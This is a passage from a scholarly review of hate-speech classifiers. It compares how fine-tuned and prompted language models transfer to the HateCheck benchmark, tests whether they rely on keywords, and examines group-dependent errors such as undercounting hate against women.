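| HateXplain | Gemma 3 12B, checklist | 0.848 | 0.935 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.924 | 0.524 | 0.658 |
| HateXplain | Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.830 | 0.947 | 0.901 |

After training on Measuring Hate Speech, BERT's and Gemma's scores differed by only 0.045 in-domain but by 0.301 on HateCheck. An in-domain score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the construct a model has learned. Both models were trained on the same labels, so the labels did not make BERT's failure inevitable. Gemma may have learned enough about meaning in pre-training that fine-tuning could connect the label with contempt for a group instead of with particular words. Alternatively, Gemma's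 pre-training data may have included HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for years. The other test sets are also public, so Gemma's better results on them don't rule this out.

A larger model does not guarantee a good result. Mistral 24B fell from 0.924 to 0.524 on HateCheck after training on HateXplain, which is close to guessing. But this result is an outlier. The same model reached 0.965 after training on Measuring Hate Speech, and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.950 after training on HateXplain. Mistral's training run may have gone wrong. Something clearly went wrong with DeBERTa, whose AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain's own test posts means that it usually ranked non-hateful posts above hateful ones.

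#### Why poor transfer is weak evidence of keyword reliance

Differences in definitions and sampling can also cause poor transfer, and Fortuna and colleagues add that online language changes quickly. Girón and colleagues changed no keywords in their experiment, so their results can't show whether poor transfer comes from these causes or from reliance on keywords.

BERT's score drops on individual datasets are more informative than the average drop. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, its score fell by about 0.07 on Stormfront and ETHOS, which contain real posts, and by 0.21 on HateCheck, which deliberately puts keywords in harmless sentences. Reliance on keywords would produce this pattern, but HateCheck's sentences are also short and uniform, unlike social media posts, which may have contributed to the larger drop.

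#### Whether the checklist does better

Girón and colleagues emphasize relative AUC, the score on a new dataset divided by the in-domain score. This measure favors methods with low in-domain scores. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. BERT scored 0.663 on HateCheck and 0.869 in-domain, which gives a relative AUC of 76%, but they report 94%. By average absolute AUC on new datasets, the checklist beat fine-tuning of the same language model in 8 of 24 comparisons. Five of the eight came from training on HateXplain and none from training on Measuring Hate Speech.

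The checklist did better than asking the same models directly whether a post was hate speech. For Gemma 3 12B, it raised the AUC on HateXplain from 0.662 to 0.831. But its prompts included explanations and examples, and its decision tree had learned from labeled posts. The direct question had neither advantage, so the gain may not have come from splitting up the concept.

In the decision trees, the question about dehumanization had the most influence, followed by those about threats and slurs. The two questions that define hate speech, about the protected target and hostility, had little influence. Girón and colleagues suggest that the more specific questions make them redundant, since dehumanizing a group already requires a target and hostility. The question about slurs had more influence with larger language models, possibly because they recognize more slurs.

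Even a method designed around concepts thus relies heavily on slurs, though that is not necessarily a fault. In the tree that Girón and colleagues examined, the first question is about slurs, and if the answer is yes, the next is whether the writer means what the post says. A slur therefore counts as evidence that can be outweighed by context. However, the language model's answers were sometimes loose, as when it counted "lunatics" as a slur.

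### Having part of the construct

If a classifier can learn a construct partially, it can perform poorly in some contexts and still have learned some of the construct in others. Balkır and colleagues' BERT model, trained on the Founta hate labels, learned part of the construct for women but a shortcut for Muslims. When it classified attacks on women, it used the target and the hostility together, much as the definition requires. When a text mentioned Muslims, the group's name was almost enough by itself for the model to label the text hateful.

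This unevenness suggests that the model had not learned "protected target" and "hostility" as separate ideas that it could combine freely. More detailed labels do not easily solve the problem. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on labels for parts of a sentence, such as "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. These models still had difficulty separating the meaning of a label from its context. A model could therefore learn that "Muslims are vermin" is hateful without learning that "are vermin" dehumanizes any group it is applied to.

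The argument from irrelevant changes therefore supports only the conclusion that BERT-type models trained on one dataset have learned something that overlaps with hate speech, to a degree that depends on the group and the context. It does not support the claim that fine-tuning can't teach the construct, since fine-tuned Gemma ranked HateCheck's sentences almost perfectly. Gemma may still not treat all groups alike, because a model can score high on average and do worse on some groups.

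### The same sentence about different groups

Researchers also use prompted language models to measure hate speech, and these models need the same checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026), Wang and Song tested four prompted models for measurement invariance: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had high balanced accuracy on HateCheck overall, between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

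Wang and Song then looked at the 421 sentences that HateCheck repeats for seven groups. For each group g, they calculated how much more often a model was wrong about that group than about the other six in the same sentence:

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h) ]

T is the set of sentences, h runs over the other six groups, and e is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and also misses it for three of the other groups, the sentence contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model misses it only for women, the sentence contributes 1. The wording is the same for every group, so differences in difficulty between sentences cancel out.

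| Model | Extra misses for women (percentage points) | Hateful sentences where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 2.2% |

MiniMax's classification depended on the group in only 0.9% of hateful sentences, and it missed two hateful sentences about women. The gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek were too large to be chance. Although both models have excellent overall accuracy, a researcher who used them to compare hate against different groups would undercount hate against women.

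The models also generated explanations for their verdicts. Hy4's explanation for "I really can't stand women like you" cited personal dislike of an individual, but its explanation for the same sentence about trans people cited an attack on a group. Wang and Song could compare 30 of the sentences about women that Hy4 missed, and 22 showed this contrast. For DeepSeek, 9 of 16 did. These explanations may not reflect what produced the verdicts, but they show that the stated criterion changed with the group.

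Some of these verdicts are defensible. DeepSeek did not count "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech because the threat did not seem to target her for being a woman. People mention women in all kinds of private quarrels, but someone who writes "that trans person" has chosen to mention the person's identity. So if a definition of hate speech requires an attack based on a protected characteristic, the choice of group may be relevant after all, as Eisenstein's point about knowledge of the task would suggest. That defense doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

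When the models were given HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women was still 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition does not mention immigration status and the model applied it literally. In Halterman and Keith's terms, these new misses came from an incomplete definition, whereas the models missed hate against women because they misapplied a complete definition.

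The 26 errors that all four models shared had a different cause. In 24 of them, the sentence abused an individual or attacked something other than a protected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences as not hateful, but the models seem to use a broader concept of hate speech. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, more than for any other group, but 8 of these 13 mistakes were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the apparent bias shrank to a gap of 3.6 points.

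Wang and Song note that fine-tuned BERT models had a similar weakness in cases involving women in 2021, and conclude that the problem is structural. The similarity doesn't establish a common cause. BERT's errors came largely from the posts it was fine-tuned on. The four prompted models received instructions and no labeled posts, so their gap must come from pre-training, later general training or the instructions. The study therefore shows that removing the skewed fine-tuning data does not guarantee invariance. It does not measure how common or large such gaps are in today's fine-tuned models. Running the same 421 sentences through Gemma before and after fine-tuning would be a direct test, but Girón and colleagues report only its overall AUC.
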